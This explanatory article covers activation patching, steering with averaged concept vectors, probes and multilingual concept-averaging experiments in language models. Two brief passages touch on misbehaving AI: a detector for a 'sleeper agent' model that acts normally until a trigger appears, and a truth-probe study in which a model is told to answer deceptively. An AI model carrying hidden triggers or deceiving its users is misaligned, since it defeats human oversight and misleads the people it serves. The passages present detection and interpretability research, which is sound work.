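# Steering language models with averaged concept vectors, and having models describe vectors in words

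## Activations, patching and steering

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. An activation, or latent vector, is the list at one layer and one point in the text. Some methods build a concept vector, which represents one concept, usually by averaging activations from many inputs. They then insert it into a running model to change what the model writes. Other methods have a language model describe in words what a vector contains.

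In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of averaged vector to steer a model and to have it describe a concept in words. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B five prompts for translating the word "book", each from a different language, and averaged the activations at that word. Then they replaced the activations for "lemon" in a French-to-Chinese translation prompt with the average, and the model output the Chinese word for book. When they inserted such an average into a prompt for dictionary definitions, the model generated a definition of a book. Neither the lemon prompt nor the definition prompt contained a word for book in any language.

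### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. Each token receives a starting vector, 1,600 numbers long in the older model GPT-2-XL, and the layers then revise that vector one after another:

h_i(j) = h_i(j−1) + f_j( h_1(j−1), …, h_i(j−1) )

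Here h_i(j) is the activation at token position i after layer j, and f_j is everything that layer j computes. A layer usually has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The inputs to f_j stop at position i because the computation at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

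Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that each part of the model writes to and later parts read from. So if a researcher adds a vector to the stream at layer 10, layer 11 receives it as part of the total, and it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

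After the last layer, a learned matrix W_U (the unembedding) turns the final vector into one score s for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

P(token k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

The model picks the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same throughout. Activations exist only during a run, so an experimenter can change them without retraining the model.

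Many of the experiments use a few-shot prompt, which gives several solved examples and then an unsolved one, so that the most likely continuation is the answer. The translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues contain five solved pairs, such as "computer" and "ordinateur", followed by the word to translate and an open quotation mark.

### Replacing an activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. With S for the source prompt and T for the target prompt, the experimenter sets

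h_i(j)[T] = h_i′(j)[S]

and lets the rest of the target run go on from there. The positions i and i′ may differ, since the two prompts need not be equally long.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across the model shows where the landmark matters. A patch can only reveal something about the difference between its two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment traces. If the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre prompt, the landmark stays constant and the patch traces the language of the prompt. If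 the two prompts differ only in "the city of" and "the country of", it traces which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

The direction of patching also matters, because each direction tests something different. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs that activation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, though both matter. If either component is enough, disrupting only one has no effect, because the other still produces the output. Real models come close to this second case. Some have backup components that compensate when a main one fails, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup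 made up about 70% of the lost effect. A weak patching result is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. A strong result at layer 20 shows that the information was present by that layer, but it doesn't show where the model computed it, because the copied activation includes the results of earlier layers.

The book-and-lemon experiment is a patch in which an average takes the place of a single copy:

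h_i(j)[T] = (1/k) Σ h(j)[S_n], summed over the k source prompts

with k = 5, and with the same replacement at every layer from j onwards. An average of this kind, with nothing subtracted from it, is a mean concept representation.

### Adding a vector

Steering leaves the existing activation in place and adds something to it:

h̃ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) published an early version that needs only two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They then added the result to the stream at a chosen layer while the model continued some other text. Without the vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with an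 insult, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The gains were smaller for toxicity, a harder target. In OPT, steering lowered the average toxicity score of continuations from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Experimenters have to find both the layer and the strength by trial and error, and an experimenter who tries many settings will report the one that worked.

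Most later work uses many prompts instead of a single pair. The difference in means is the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being English sentences, cancels in the subtraction. A mean concept representation keeps these shared features. This suits patching, where the new vector replaces the old one and has to contain all the information the old one did. It is less obviously suitable for steering, where the new vector is added to the old one.

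### Reading an activation

An experimenter can also leave the run alone and try to find out what an activation contains. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations. In its usual linear form it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are learned and g converts the result into a prediction, for instance "true statement" or "false statement". Such a classifier can succeed for the wrong reasons. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues recommend is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much better the real one does.

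The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from the middle of the model, computing W_U h_i(j) as if layer j were the last, to get a ranked list of tokens. The list is only a rough guide, because middle layers may not represent information in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens was applied at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But patching the same activation into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

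A verbaliser is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes sentences about it, rather than producing a label or a list of tokens. It can be the original model, with the activation patched into a suitable prompt, or a copy trained for the purpose. Low-rank adaptation, the method of *LoRA* (2021), reduces the number of values to train by freezing the original weights and learning only a correction to each weight matrix, expressed as the product BA of two thin matrices. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full retraining.

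Verbalising a vector by patching it into a prompt involves both reading and intervening. When Llama 2 defines a book from an averaged vector, the vector causes the definition. This shows what the model can do with the vector in the receiving prompt, but not whether it relied on the same information in the runs that the vector came from.

### Whether the model uses what a reader finds

Reading information from a layer's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since a layer may compute something that no later layer uses. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

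Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a vector that separated two concepts in a model's activations but did not reliably steer the model's choices. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled, and the paper looked for that distinction inside Google's Gemma 3 4B. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, Walsh and Barkett computed a difference in means at layer 18, which separated settled from unsettled outcomes on held-out prompts. They then steered along it while the model chose wagers in 648 scenarios. The median change was zero at every strength, and steering in the opposite direction slightly raised the average wager when it should have lowered it. This is a null result for one small model, one layer and one token position. Steering along a closely related direction barely changed even the model's own labelling of scenarios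 as settled or not (the share labelled "settled" rose from 14% to about 20%). The vector may therefore be a poor way to control a distinction the model does use, though the steering failure could not have been predicted from how well the vector separated the prompts.

A finer test requires breaking activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary entries features, and hope that each one stands for a single recognisable concept. It is hard to say how far this hope is justified. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation complicate any conclusion about effectiveness.

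*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used such features to examine a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was told to answer deceptively and labelled factual statements "True" or "False". Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and a random set 1%. When the rankings come from one half of the statements and the measurements from the other, the contrast shrinks to about 12% against 8.5%, so the 27% is best taken as an upper figure. The order is still the same in every check, and much of what this probe responds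 to has little to do with how the model answers.

The best layer for reading a concept can differ from the best layer for steering with it. According to *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of multimodal models, probes work best where a representation has become fully separable, while steering works best at earlier layers, before the output token is fixed. Choosing a steering layer by its probe score is therefore likely to select one that is too late.

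Reading activations without changing them is enough for some purposes, such as detection, where the detector only has to respond to the right inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. A difference in mean activations, computed from a few question-and-answer pairs about doing something dangerous, was enough to tell triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. A successful intervention is evidence that a vector influences the output, but it falls well short of explaining the model's behavior, since the added vector may alter several features at once or affect the output by a route the model does not normally use.

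### Concepts as directions

Steering and linear probes both assume something about geometry. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of activations: the projection of an activation onto φ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ makes it stronger. In the strong form, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

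h ≈ Σ α_n φ_n

and if that were exactly right, averaging and subtracting activations would be a natural way to isolate one of them. The idea gained currency with older word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman".

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all concepts are linear, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. Because Sunday leads back to Monday, no single direction means "later in the week". The survey also lists many concepts for which a direction works well, including sentiment and, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge. These examples support the weak form, that some concepts are linear, which Lee and colleagues fairly criticize as almost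 impossible to refute.

They propose making the claim specific by naming the model, the layer, the definition of the concept and the data. Those details can reverse a result. Linear probes on a model of the board game Othello did poorly at telling black pieces from white (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% when the categories were changed to "mine" and "yours". The layer also matters because the best-known mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only the final layer, just before the unembedding. Most steering happens in the middle of the model, where the case for linear directions has to rest on experiments.

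So the hypothesis is a working assumption that has to be tested for each concept. For a vector built by averaging, we still need to know how putting it back into a model changes the output, and whether the model's description of the vector in words can be trusted.

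## What averaging does to a concept vector

Suppose a model reads the word for "book" in several languages, in one prompt per language, and suppose the activation at that word is always a sum of three vectors:

h_i = c + ℓ_i + n_i

The concept part c is the same in every prompt. The language part ℓ_i depends on the language of prompt i, and the context noise n_i covers everything else about that prompt. Dumas and colleagues write activations in nearly the same way, but they place the concept and language parts in orthogonal subspaces so that either can change without the other. This additive form is an assumption and a special case of the linear representation hypothesis. It gives fairly exact predictions about averaging.

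### Cleaner and shorter

Averaging over k prompts gives

h̄ = c + (1/k) Σ ℓ_i + (1/k) Σ n_i

Averaging k vectors leaves the concept part unchanged, because it is the same in each one. The language parts point in different directions. If each has length L and they are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length L√k by Pythagoras' theorem, so their average has length L/√k. Context noise shrinks at the same rate on average, provided it is independent between prompts and has no preferred direction. Halving the language parts and noise that remain therefore takes four times as many prompts.

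In a simple example without noise, the concept part has length 3, and each language part has length 4 and is at right angles to the concept part and to the other language parts. Cosine, the usual measure of how closely two vectors align, is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Languages averaged | Length of language remainder | Length of average | Cosine with concept part |
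|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.61 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 3.03 | 0.99 |

Averaging over more languages brings the vector closer to the concept's direction but also shortens it. The effect of the shortening depends on how the vector is used. At a fixed steering strength α, the one-language and sixteen-language vectors both push 3α along the concept. The one-language vector also pushes 4α along its language, while the sixteen-language vector pushes only α along language-specific directions. If the experimenter first rescales both vectors to length 1, the push along the concept is 0.60α with one language and 0.95α with sixteen. In patching, where the sixteen-language average replaces an activation, later layers receive a vector of length 3.16 instead of the usual 5.

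The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the language parts are at right angles to each other, since related languages probably have related language parts. If every pair of language parts has cosine ρ, averaging k languages leaves a remainder of length L√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below L√ρ. With ρ = 0.25 this minimum is 2, so averaging even hundreds of languages could not exceed the cosine of 0.83 that four languages reach when their parts are at right angles.

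Some evidence supports the additive form itself. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) treats the activation for "capital of Canada" as an Ottawa part plus an English part, and that for the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada" as the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. If that is right, any weighted average of the two activations contains the full Ottawa part. When the experimenters inserted such averages, accuracy was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. This result fits the additive form, but it also fits the weaker idea that both activations lie in one region that the model decodes as Ottawa.

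The language part does not disappear in the middle of the model. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B's activations on translations of the same European Parliament sentences. At layer 8 of 16, the activations still formed three clear clusters by language. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging over languages helped, but averaging over prompt contexts with the languages fixed did not. Varying the context shrinks only n_i, so the language part was probably the larger obstacle in their task.

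An experimenter can also estimate the language part and remove it. *When Less Language is More* (2025) averages many inputs in each language, which cancels their content and keeps the language. It then puts these averages in a matrix and splits the space into a shared subspace and a language-specific one at right angles to it.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used the shortening to diagnose unreliable steering. Braun computed averages for 36 datasets of assistant behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and compared each average with its individual differences. Where those differences disagreed in direction, the average was short relative to them, and steering with it tended to be less reliable.

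Braun also measured how many examples an average needs, by comparing averages over random subsets with the average over 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly high because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs. They also show only that the average has stabilized, and a stable average can still contain a good deal besides the concept.

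### What all the inputs share

Averaging removes only what varies between the inputs. If every prompt has the same layout, every text is formal, or all the examples are about one topic, the average contains that feature at full strength along with the concept.

One shared component is present whatever the prompts are. Activations in language models do not spread evenly around zero but sit off to one side, in a consistent direction. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as

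x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

where f is the behaviour that the dataset demonstrates, b is the common offset and v_i is noise. As the number of examples grows, the noise averages out and the mean approaches αf + b. The offset is large and carries no information about this particular dataset.

Suppose the earlier example also has an offset of length 12, at right angles to everything else. A single activation then has length 13 and a cosine of 0.23 with the concept part. Averaging over sixteen languages raises that cosine to 0.24. The averages for two unrelated concepts over the same languages have a cosine of 0.94 with each other.

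Something close to this happened in GPT-2 XL when Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. They used the logit lens to list the five tokens nearest to each average, and all three lists were identical: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful". After they subtracted the mean activation on a sample of general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". This subtraction is called mean-centring:

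v = μ_target − μ_general

In the worked example, subtracting the mean activation over general text removes the offset and brings the cosine back to 0.95. It does not remove the effect of a template or topic that the target examples share but general text does not.

The difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, also removes a shared template, register or topic, provided that the contrasting examples behind μ₋ have the same ones. However, it also subtracts anything peculiar to the contrasting set. Subtracting "lemon" from "book" in the same sixteen languages cancels the language parts exactly but leaves c_book − c_lemon. If the two concept parts are equally long and at right angles, this difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with c_book, the concept part for "book". Subtracting an average over nine unrelated concepts instead gives 0.95. A single opposite therefore works well when the experimenter wants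 the contrast itself, as with "Love" and "Hate", but poorly for isolating "book". Subtraction also adds the sampling noise of a second mean, which makes the noise √2 times as large when both sets are the same size.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their contrasts from multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer, and the vector is the average difference at the letter:

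v = (1/|D|) Σ [ a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter) ]

The wording of the questions cancels because both sets contain the same questions. Pairing them has no further effect, since the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The answer letter can still affect the vector, because activations in these prompts always separate by whether the letter is A or B. If A were the matching answer in 70% of the questions, 40% of the difference between the letters would remain in the vector, however many questions went into it.

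Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a bias. For ten concepts, they built a balanced dataset and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. They computed each steering vector as the concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts' means. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so the topic made up about 72% of its squared length. The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

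Removing the topic direction from the vector restored the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing what the unwanted feature is. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps only directions along which the target concept's activations spread more than those of the other concepts, and it reached a score of 0.543.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) filters the activations before averaging them. The method amplifies the autoencoder features that best separate positive from negative examples, rebuilds the activations and takes the difference in means. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the steering success rate for all six concepts tested, by between 2 and 16 percentage points. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so the smallest gain represents one more successful response.

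### A guarantee for the worst case

Labels may also fail to match the concept the model uses. For instance, a dataset of true and false statements contains human misconceptions, and the model may rely on something that only correlates with truth. In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose proved that the difference in means is the safest direction to add in this situation.

The proof concerns a concept with two values, 0 and 1. It assumes that a linear score η(x) = β·x + a, with unknown β, captures the model's own version of the concept, and that this score predicts the experimenter's labels better than any constant guess. The measure of prediction error must be convex and must never increase as the score moves towards the correct label, which is true of most standard measures.

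Under these assumptions, β·δ is always positive, where δ is the difference in means. If it were zero or negative, examples labelled 1 would on average score no higher than examples labelled 0, and such a score cannot predict the labels better than a constant guess.

Suppose the experimenter adds a vector of fixed length in direction u. The score changes in proportion to u·β, and the experimenter wants to choose u so that the worst case over all permitted β is as good as possible. Belrose showed that the best choice is u = δ/‖δ‖. Any other direction has a component at right angles to δ, and β can be arbitrarily negative along that component. In two dimensions, if δ = (1, 0), then β = (1, −2) is permitted. A unit step along δ raises the score by 1, but a unit step along (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees away, lowers it by 0.4.

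The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because β·δ can be positive and tiny. It also doesn't rule out side effects. The topic-skewed vectors of Xenos and colleagues are also differences in means, up to scale, and the theorem doesn't rule out side effects from the topic mixed into them. A later post from EleutherAI proves a similar result for erasing a two-valued concept.

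### From one pair to many

The arithmetic is older than its use in large language models. By 2016 researchers could make faces in generated images smile by shifting a model's activations along one direction. In some early work on language models, researchers used gradient descent to search for each steering vector separately. The 2023 method of Turner and colleagues needs no search, but it uses a single pair of prompts, so every other difference between the two prompts stays in the vector instead of averaging out. Panickssery and colleagues noted that the method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and used hundreds of pairs instead.

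Also in 2023, Todd and colleagues looked for function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Given the prompt "England:", a model steered with the capital vector should answer "London". Their simplest version was a plain average, used as a baseline for a more complicated method. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes it as the average of one layer's activations over few-shot prompts that demonstrate the task.

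Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted a general mean from this baseline. At layer 15 of GPT-J-6B, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly through gains in naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer, though, and how far a layer's activations sit from zero did not predict whether it would help, so the offset probably only partly explains why centring works.

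### When the additive form fails

The derivation assumes c is the same vector in every language. If concept and language interact, each activation has an extra term g(c, ℓ_i) that depends on both. Averaging keeps what these terms have in common and shrinks the rest, so the result may lose a shade of meaning that only one language expresses. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as an example of a kind of concept they did not study. They also leave open whether concept and language interact in subtler ways for the simple nouns they did study.

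A concept can also have several clusters even within one language. Toxic comments include threats, insults and obscenities, and there may be no single displacement that turns all of them into harmless text. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, make this precise with optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. For two Gaussian distributions with means m₁ and m₂, the best map is

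T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

where the matrix A reshapes one cloud of points into the other. When the two clouds have the same shape and orientation, A drops out and the map is x + (m₂ − m₁), which is steering with the difference in means. Otherwise the single vector is only an approximation. Abdullaev and colleagues instead divide both sets into clusters, give each cluster its own displacement, and move each activation by a mixture that favours the nearest clusters.

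Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proved that these displacements are closely tied to the single vector. If cluster i contains a share p_i of the examples and has displacement D_i, then

Σ p_i D_i = μ₊ − μ₋

however the method pairs the clusters of one set with those of the other. Suppose 70% of toxic examples need a displacement of (1, 0) and 30% need (0, 1). The difference in means is (0.7, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.92 with the displacement the larger group needs and only 0.39 with the other. The identity also means that a clustered method can improve on the single vector only if it weights the clusters differently for different tokens.

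With default settings, the clustered method's weights stayed close to the cluster sizes, and in all eight of Makarov's equivalence tests the method performed the same as adding the difference in means at every layer. At strong steering, a version with 32 clusters and much more selective weights left 37–39% less toxicity than the single vector in Gemma-2-2B and 51–61% less in Granite-3.1-2B. But adding a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters also left up to 30% less, so some of the gain may come from finding a better single direction.

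Averaging over languages can also mix different senses of a word, because a word in one language may have several translations with different meanings. The English "spring" is "printemps" in French if it means the season and "ressort" if it means a coil. Suppose three of five prompts use the season sense and two use the coil sense, and the concept parts for the two senses are equally long and at right angles. The average over the five prompts then has a cosine of 0.83 with the season part and 0.55 with the coil part. Adding more prompts in the same proportions makes this mixture more stable without bringing it closer to either sense.

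## Translating a concept averaged over several languages

Researchers can test whether an average over languages still represents a concept by making a model translate it. Dumas and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, using 200 pairs of prompts in each experiment. The two prompts in each pair translate different words between different languages, as in the earlier example with "book" in the source prompt and "lemon" in the target prompt. After each patch, the researchers recorded which concept the model named and in which language.

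They scored each concept by the total probability of the first tokens of all its accepted translations. For example, the French for "shop" can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique". They took such alternatives from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. They left out any pair of concepts whose translations could start with the same token, so that each probability belongs to one concept in one language.

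### The output language comes first

In the first experiment, the source prompt translates from German to Italian and the target prompt from French to Chinese. The experimenters copied the activation at the last token of the prompt, the open quotation mark where the answer should begin, at one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
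| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| about 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

At the last position, the model determines the output language in earlier layers than the concept. A vector copied at layers 0 to 11 does not change the answer, because it contains nothing specific to the source prompt's task, and later layers take both the language and the word from the target prompt. A vector copied at layers 12 to 16 contains the source prompt's output language but not yet its concept. Later layers take the concept from the French word "citron" earlier in the target prompt, and the model writes "limone". From about layer 16, the copied vector also contains the concept, and the model gives the source prompt's answer.

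Dumas and colleagues checked the early layers with a source prompt that paired random words in random languages, so there was no translation task to infer. Patching from it at layers 0 to 11 did not lower accuracy either. When the source prompt contained only a label and a quotation mark, accuracy fell from layer 4 onwards. The model therefore probably uses the layout of the examples to build an early vector at the last position that marks where the answer goes.

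This order may be specific to translation. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues, in parallel work, found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts. The middle stage, with "lemon" in Italian, was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests the two steps overlap more in those models.

### Separate or entangled

Even if language and concept reach the last position at different layers, they could still be inseparable at the word itself. Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses. If concept and language are separate, the model represents "citron" with the same lemon concept it uses for every language, and needs one decoding step for each output language. If they are entangled, the model represents lemon differently in French and German, and needs a different translation step for each pair of languages. With ten languages, the first hypothesis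 requires ten decoding steps and the second requires ninety translation steps.

To compare the hypotheses, they moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. The prompt's last position picks up the concept over roughly layers 16 to 20, so they replaced the word's activation at layer j and every later layer. With a single German source prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability as long as j was 15 or lower. Patches that started later failed because information from the French word had already begun to reach the last position. This result fits both hypotheses, since a representation that entangles "book" with German could still pass through a German-to-Chinese translation step.

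The hypotheses predict different results for an average over languages. If the concept part is the same in every language, averaging preserves it. If the model has five language-specific concepts, their average is not a concept in any of the five languages and no translation step can use it, so the probability of the right Chinese word should fall. The five source prompts had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. Replacing the French word's activations with the average raised the probability of the right Chinese word above its level with the single German prompt.

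The same improvement appeared in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote.

This is good evidence against strong entanglement, but it doesn't rule out a weaker kind. Suppose a model has five language-specific versions of "book" that lie close together and far from every version of "lemon". Their average would still be nearest to "book", and a translation step that tolerates small errors would still work, so the experiment can't distinguish one shared concept from five similar ones.

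### The control and its gaps

The gain disappeared when Dumas and colleagues averaged over contexts only, using five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words. They suggest that a model may map a word to the right concept in some languages but not in others. Averaging in other languages can correct a wrong mapping from German, which more German prompts would only repeat.

The control does not rule out simpler explanations. The five-language average includes languages that the model may process better than German, and a single prompt in the best of them might have done as well. One of the five source prompts also translates from Chinese, the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average comes from the Chinese word that the model has to produce. Copying that word could account for some of the gain.

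The range of concepts was narrow too. They came from a list of 200 picturable words in Basic English, such as "apple" and "ant", and the 200 pairs in the German-to-Italian experiment covered only 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. Dumas and colleagues caution that more complex concepts might behave differently. They also score only the first token of the answer, which can be right even when the whole word is wrong.

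### The same test during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) closed several of these gaps in *When Meanings Meet*. They ran the averaging experiment on 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. From a dictionary of 2,147 concepts with human translations, they chose 256 pairs of nouns covering 398 concepts, including abstract and rare ones. The model had to produce the whole expected word, because "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token, and scoring only that token could count one as the other.

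They also kept the languages apart. The average never includes the input or output language of the target prompt, and it never includes English. For a French-to-English target that leaves seven languages (Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese), which form 42 ordered pairs. The experiment compares four conditions, shown here for the concept "curtain":

| Condition | Where the concept comes from |
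|---|---|
| No patch | The model translates French "rideau" into English |
| Many languages | Average over 42 language pairs, none with French or English |
| English copying | One prompt that repeats English "curtain" |
| Same pair | One prompt that translates "rideau" from French to English |

In the last three conditions, the vectors replace those of another French word, such as "triomphe", from layer 10 onwards. The main results come from patches at layer 10, but patches worked up to about layer 14 of the model's 24.

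For most target pairs, the many-language average was at least as accurate as direct translation at checkpoints throughout training. Körner and colleagues conclude that a shared concept space emerges early. The earliest checkpoints are weak evidence for this, because the model often output gibberish there, and matching direct translation means little when direct translation fails. The many-language condition never lagged far behind English copying, which is stronger evidence. If the model had first built English concepts and only later attached other languages to them, English copying should have become accurate well before the average did.

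The average also worked in two larger models. In Apertus 8B, whose training data includes 1,811 languages, it already worked at the first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on an English corpus that probably contained other languages by accident. Its accuracy with the average improved during training, but English copying was generally better, especially early on. A shared space therefore seems to need some multilingual data, though perhaps not much.

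### Output languages and rare words

With the patch, the input language of the target prompt mattered much less. This would be expected if the languages share a space, because the patch replaces the result of reading the input word. The output language still mattered. Gains were largest for English (half the data for most of training), smaller for Chinese (3–4%) and smallest for Russian (2–3%). The model can have a usable vector for a concept without being able to name it reliably in Russian.

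Word frequency had a similar effect. With English as the output language, the model translated the most frequent words correctly from early in training, with or without the patch. Rare words were more often wrong with the patch, and the model almost never got some of them right. When the input language was French or Spanish, which the model reads well, patching produced more errors on the rarest concepts than direct translation did. This is likely because the model has not aligned its representations of rare words across languages. In the additive form, the concept part would then differ between languages, and averaging would blur it.

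Translation improved in the last tenth of training, particularly for languages with less data. Körner and colleagues attribute this to a change in the translated texts, which had mostly paired English with one other language but then aligned several languages with one another. But at the same point, the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% and cut the share of English from 50% to 32.5%, so the cause is hard to isolate.

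*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. It compared models of Finnish and English trained with different amounts of translated text. The share of highly language-agnostic neurons peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15, and more translated text made no notable difference to that share. The paper counted neurons rather than running a patching test, so the two results could both be right.

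### What changed in the translations

To learn why more answers matched the dictionary, Körner and colleagues had native speakers label all the patched outputs in English and Chinese, and those for 111 concepts in Russian. The labels separate exact matches and synonyms from near misses, such as a more general word ("drink" for "liquor"), a related word of the same kind ("dress" for "skirt"), a wrong grammatical form or an untranslated word. On 120 English outputs, three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

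Near misses outnumbered completely wrong answers in every language setting, so the averaged vectors evidently contain a good part of the meaning even when the model doesn't produce the expected word. However, near misses are defined broadly and include untranslated words and loose associations such as "arrow" for "archer".

The annotation also showed that some of the gains were changes in behaviour, such as choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, rather than better translation. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". When translating it directly, the model could answer "avocado", which is correct but not the sense the dictionary expected. With the patch, it answered "attorney". Similarly, the Spanish "mañana" means both "morning" and "tomorrow", and the patch changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow".

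This happens because the experimenters build the average from the words for one dictionary concept in seven languages, and most languages have different words for a lawyer and an avocado. Averaging keeps the sense that all the source words share at full strength and weakens any second sense found in only one language. An average can therefore isolate one sense if the source words share it, or mix senses if they don't.

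Other gains came from words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning. EuroLLM learned to copy words by its second checkpoint, before it could translate well, and it kept copying in some cases where it should have translated. For example, the French "tour" can mean a tower, but without the patch the model repeated "tour" as its English answer. Here the patch did correct the answer to "tower", but it also replaced the activations of the French word, so the model no longer had a French spelling to copy.

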